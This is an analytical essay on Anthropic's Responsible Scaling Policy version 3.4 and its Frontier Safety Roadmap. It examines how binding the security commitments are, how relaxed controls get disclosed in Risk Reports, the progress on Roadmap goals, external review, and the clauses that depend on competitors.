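In version 2.2, Anthropic described the RSP as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead introduces it as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Its main table has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and another for what it thinks every leading developer should do.

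Some statements in the company's own column are worded more strongly than others. The table below sorts the main statements about security, including some from other parts of the policy and from the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

| Security measure | Key wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections for models that could help with known weapons | "We will maintain or improve on" | Commitment |
| Equally strong protections for more uses, once a model could help create novel weapons | "We will apply" | Commitment that starts at the threshold |
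| Risk Reports every three to six months, including security measures | "We will publish" | Commitment |
| Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't show that the risk is contained | "We will delay" | Commitment that depends on competitors |
| Keeping small teams from causing a catastrophe with stolen weights | "We expect to continuously meet" | Expectation |
| Research on extreme security; central records of AI development | "We will", but also "not hard commitments" | Goal |
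| Broad upgrade of internal security | "we will aim to achieve" | Goal |
| Precautions against opportunistic theft; roughly SL4 at higher thresholds | "This will likely require" | Recommendation |

The research and record-keeping are hard to classify as commitments or goals. In the policy's table, Anthropic says it "will" complete them once AI can automate research. But they are also goals in the Roadmap, and Anthropic says Roadmap goals are not hard commitments. According to a footnote, the table's company column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so where the table is firmer than its source, the source presumably prevails.

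### What does "maintain or improve on" require?

The footnote also affects the central promise. In the Roadmap, Anthropic says only that it "plan[s] to maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, but it adds that its protections "will be at least as rigorous as those we have in place today". Together, the two documents commit Anthropic to a minimum level of protection but leave it free to change its methods.

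The minimum itself is harder to identify. Until February 2026 the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 defined it, but that standard is no longer in the policy. There are three plausible replacements:

- The May 2025 announcement of ASL-3, to which the new policy links. It explains what "ASL-3 protections" refers to and describes the first set of controls.
- Anthropic's practice in February 2026. The Roadmap's "today" appears under a heading dated 22 February, and the first Risk Report, published that month, describes the controls then in use.
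- The most recent Risk Report, because Anthropic has to follow its description or report the differences.

February 2026 is the best baseline for the promise, since only the Roadmap ties it to a date. Anthropic left that date unchanged when it updated the Roadmap in October. Read literally, the promise would let Anthropic withdraw an improvement it made in the summer, as long as its security stayed as good as in February. The policy's wording, "equally or more robust measures over time", could also mean that each improvement becomes the new minimum. Anthropic has not said which reading it intends.

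The minimum is more precise for misuse than for theft. For misuse, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its "initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it built to block help with weapons. Testers could check this by attacking the old and new filters and comparing the results. For theft, Anthropic promises only "a number of noteworthy security controls" in the same sentence.

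Maintaining controls is also different from maintaining protection. Suppose AI tools make criminal hackers much more capable in 2027 while Anthropic's controls stay the same. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to strengthen its controls until it was again highly protected against those hackers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would arguably have kept its promise, because its measures would be as robust as before. Anthropic says it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The Roadmap keeps the old test, being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", as a goal that Anthropic hopes and expects to meet.

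In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a list of required controls with a required result. The 2026 policy commits Anthropic to controls again, but doesn't list them. It also drops the definitions of insiders and the lists of attackers in and out of scope. After the argument over cloud providers' staff, Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording. Anthropic removed the disputed wording, so readers can no longer tell from the policy whether it promises any protection against those staff.

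### A lower bar for the industry

The recommendation for the same threshold seems less demanding for other developers than ASL-3 was for Anthropic. The threshold is close to the old CBRN-3, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons, not radiological or nuclear ones.

ASL-3 was meant to stop organised crime, terrorist groups and corporate spies, including persistent ones. Under the new recommendation, developers will probably need "precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights", such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. Those measures would help much more against a criminal who attacks thousands of companies with the same virus than against a terrorist group that pays skilled hackers to spend three months on one AI company.

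However, the precautions are only Anthropic's guess at how to meet a broader test. The test is that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. A careful argument would have to cover the terrorist group and its hackers, as well as a large criminal gang that steals the weights and posts them online, where small teams could download them. A developer who took the test seriously might therefore end up with something like ASL-3 after all.

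The lower bar matches Karnofsky's view that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough for this threat. Anthropic's own promise to maintain ASL-3 is stricter. If its security fell to roughly ASL-2, it would break that promise but could still claim to take the precautions it recommends to others.

### What happens when Anthropic relaxes a control?

Once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. This doesn't apply to temporary changes, but Anthropic must still report noteworthy ones.

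Suppose that on 1 December 2026 Anthropic lets people with powerful cloud accounts stay logged in for eight hours instead of the one hour described in February. Version 3.4 does not require the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the change first. Anthropic then decides whether the change is "noteworthy", a word it does not define. If Anthropic decides the change is minor, it does not have to report it.

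If the change is noteworthy, Anthropic will generally describe it in the next Risk Report and explain what it means for the overall level of risk. The previous report came out on 14 August, so the next is due by 14 February 2027. The information goes to different groups in different amounts:

- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and promptly share it with the board and the Trust.
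- At least 200 employees see the full text, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions.
- The public sees a version from which Anthropic may remove details that could help an attacker. It must show where it removed something and aim to give a brief reason.

In this example the public learns of the change within 11 weeks, but it could take much longer. A Risk Report may describe Anthropic's practices as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If the February report covers the period to 15 January and Anthropic relaxes the control on 16 January, it could wait until the August report, about seven months later, to disclose the change. Anthropic also has to publish extra analyses between reports in response to new models, but relaxing a control doesn't trigger one.

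An employee who thinks that eight-hour sessions break the promise to maintain ASL-3 can report it, anonymously if they wish. They no longer have to go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, because Anthropic now also offers at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Since February 2026, staff have also had a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Whether they would be right depends on how the two promises fit together. The most sensible reading is that Anthropic may weaken a single control if it reports the change, but must make up for it elsewhere so that its overall security gets no worse. For example, it could add an alert for unusual activity during the longer sessions. But a company that wanted to avoid the commitment could read "or" as permission to weaken anything it reports.

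Small changes to security could also add up. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that some observers worry the new policy could let risk rise gradually without any single point that sets off an alarm. Their concern was the loss of fixed capability thresholds, but the same could happen with security controls if Anthropic relaxed ten of them slightly and judged none of the changes noteworthy.

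The clause is still an improvement in openness. Under version 2.2, replacing one control with another was largely an internal matter for Anthropic as long as it met the standard. The August Risk Report disclosed that classifiers had been off for contractors for eleven months, so reports of this kind can include embarrassing failures.

### The Roadmap's security goals

Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on 19 February 2026. By late October it had met or largely met three security goals, one of them after moving the deadline, and two were still open.

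| Goal | First deadline | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; recorded on 2 April |
| Study how Anthropic could work under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that links Claude's output to particular weights | 30 September 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's judgment |
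| Keep central records of AI development and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added data centre and platform security |

The moonshots are research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and changed goals, lists seven candidates from February. They included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a trial in which even researchers would reach models only through controlled software. Both would have addressed the threat from trusted insiders, which Anthropic had excluded from ASL-3. Anthropic instead chose to build a small-scale imitation of a highly secure research environment, which was also on the list, and added a new project on the link between output and weights.

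Anthropic first had to list the components needed for the secure environment and estimate costs and timelines. In May it postponed this by four and a half months so that the same people could work on the broader list of improvements. That was probably sensible, since an intruder needs only one weak point. Anthropic was then sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototype environments and was testing how much they slowed down work. It planned to isolate some of the systems that answer requests "in the near future". This is narrower than isolating all its research, but it is a considerable change from Anthropic's position five months earlier.

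Anthropic did little on the physical security that was supposed to accompany the isolated networks. It said it had prioritized other work and had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. Because Anthropic assesses its own progress, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the goal remains unmet.

The other prototype checks that an answer came from a specific set of weights. If an attacker secretly replaced Claude with an altered copy, the answers would no longer match the original weights. As part of this work, Anthropic started signing all the text its models produce internally, and the signatures have already exposed one harmless fault. The check protects more against tampering than theft, because it would not detect a thief who copied the weights and left the original alone.

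The open goals matter more now because the threshold for automated research was met early. Anthropic had thought it plausible that AI could automate research as soon as early 2027 and expected to have accomplished most of its goals "by that point". It declared in its November 2026 stock-market filing that the threshold had been met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. The central records and the broad upgrade were unfinished as of the October update. Anthropic has not missed a deadline, because the policy doesn't require either to be finished when the threshold is met, but this shows that setting a goal guarantees little when AI progresses faster than expected.

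### When must outsiders review the security claims?

A Risk Report must have an external review if it covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition applies.

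The November filing makes the first condition more pressing, but it is unclear whether any particular model meets it, because Anthropic's finding did not extend to its newest released model. The second condition is also debatable for security, because readers cannot judge how well the security controls work without the caveats redacted from the August report. Anthropic could answer that the missing details would not change a reader's view of the overall risk.

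According to the policy's table, an external party will review the Risk Reports at this threshold whether or not Anthropic redacts them heavily. The table is only an overview, so the narrower rule probably applies.

Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish their disagreements. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

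These conditions are good for judging an argument but less suitable for judging security. Reviewers must be experts in testing AI for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but the policy does not require any of them to know about network security. Anthropic may divide the report among specialists, so it could hire a security firm to review the security part. Even then, the firm would be reviewing a document. It could point out controls that sound weak, but the procedure does not give it a chance to try to break in.

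Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than external reviewers usually have. It set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for publishing a proposal on how governments could support such access. If the evaluators are allowed to examine security systems as well as models, they could supply much of the evidence that the written reviews lack.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

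An appendix to version 3.4 commits Anthropic to do more in three situations:

1. Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary while it still has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
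3. A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to catch up but need not delay.

The first two situations could require security close to SL4, because Anthropic would measure the arguments against its own recommendations. But the most likely situation falls between them. If two rivals have models as capable as Anthropic's and only one protects its weights against states, neither rule requires a delay, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not all its competitors are careful.

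The third rule might still apply, but cost is an obstacle. Anthropic has to persuade the companies it rents data centres from to redesign them, while a cloud company can redesign its own. Lack of evidence is another obstacle. AI companies keep the details of their security secret, partly for good reasons, so a rival could have excellent protection that Anthropic never learns about. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

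Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also stated that it may pause when none of these rules applies, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic is evidently willing to give up some sales for security. But outside the situations in the appendix, it can choose whether to pause and can end a pause at any time.

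### How binding is the new policy?

Most press coverage treated the rewrite as a retreat. Anthropic no longer promises to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one, but it has not promised to continue either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* slightly overstated this by reporting that Anthropic "would not stop" in that case.

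The blogger thezvi goes further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, finding "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He mainly objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. Anthropic partly concedes this in the policy, where it warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's and says that independent bodies should ideally judge the arguments.

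thezvi's verdict is a little harsh when applied to security, because the promise to maintain ASL-3 sets a minimum that does not depend on a new argument each time. GovAI also thought the rewrite kept the existing protections. But the minimum is vague enough that only a large reduction in security would clearly breach it. thezvi found the Roadmap mostly "very high level", with some good details.

In an earlier post, thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, making its future promises harder to trust. He credited the company with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rules. His argument also applies to the new minimum, since the board can revise it as it revised the old standard.

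Anthropic defends its "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals as a way to put pressure on itself, because a public deadline helps managers get many departments to work on security when commercial priorities compete for their time. The company also argues that Risk Reports can draw attention to gaps between its own security and what the industry needs, and so help persuade governments to act.

The main evidence Anthropic gives for this pressure is its work on ASL-3. But ASL-3 was a requirement for models like Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had to meet it to keep releasing better ones, so the success of that work is better evidence for binding rules than for voluntary goals. The Roadmap's first eight months provide more direct evidence and are fairly encouraging, since Anthropic finished two research prototypes by the end of September. The broad upgrade due in July 2027 is a harder test because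 it will take work across the whole company and Anthropic can postpone it without breaking the policy.
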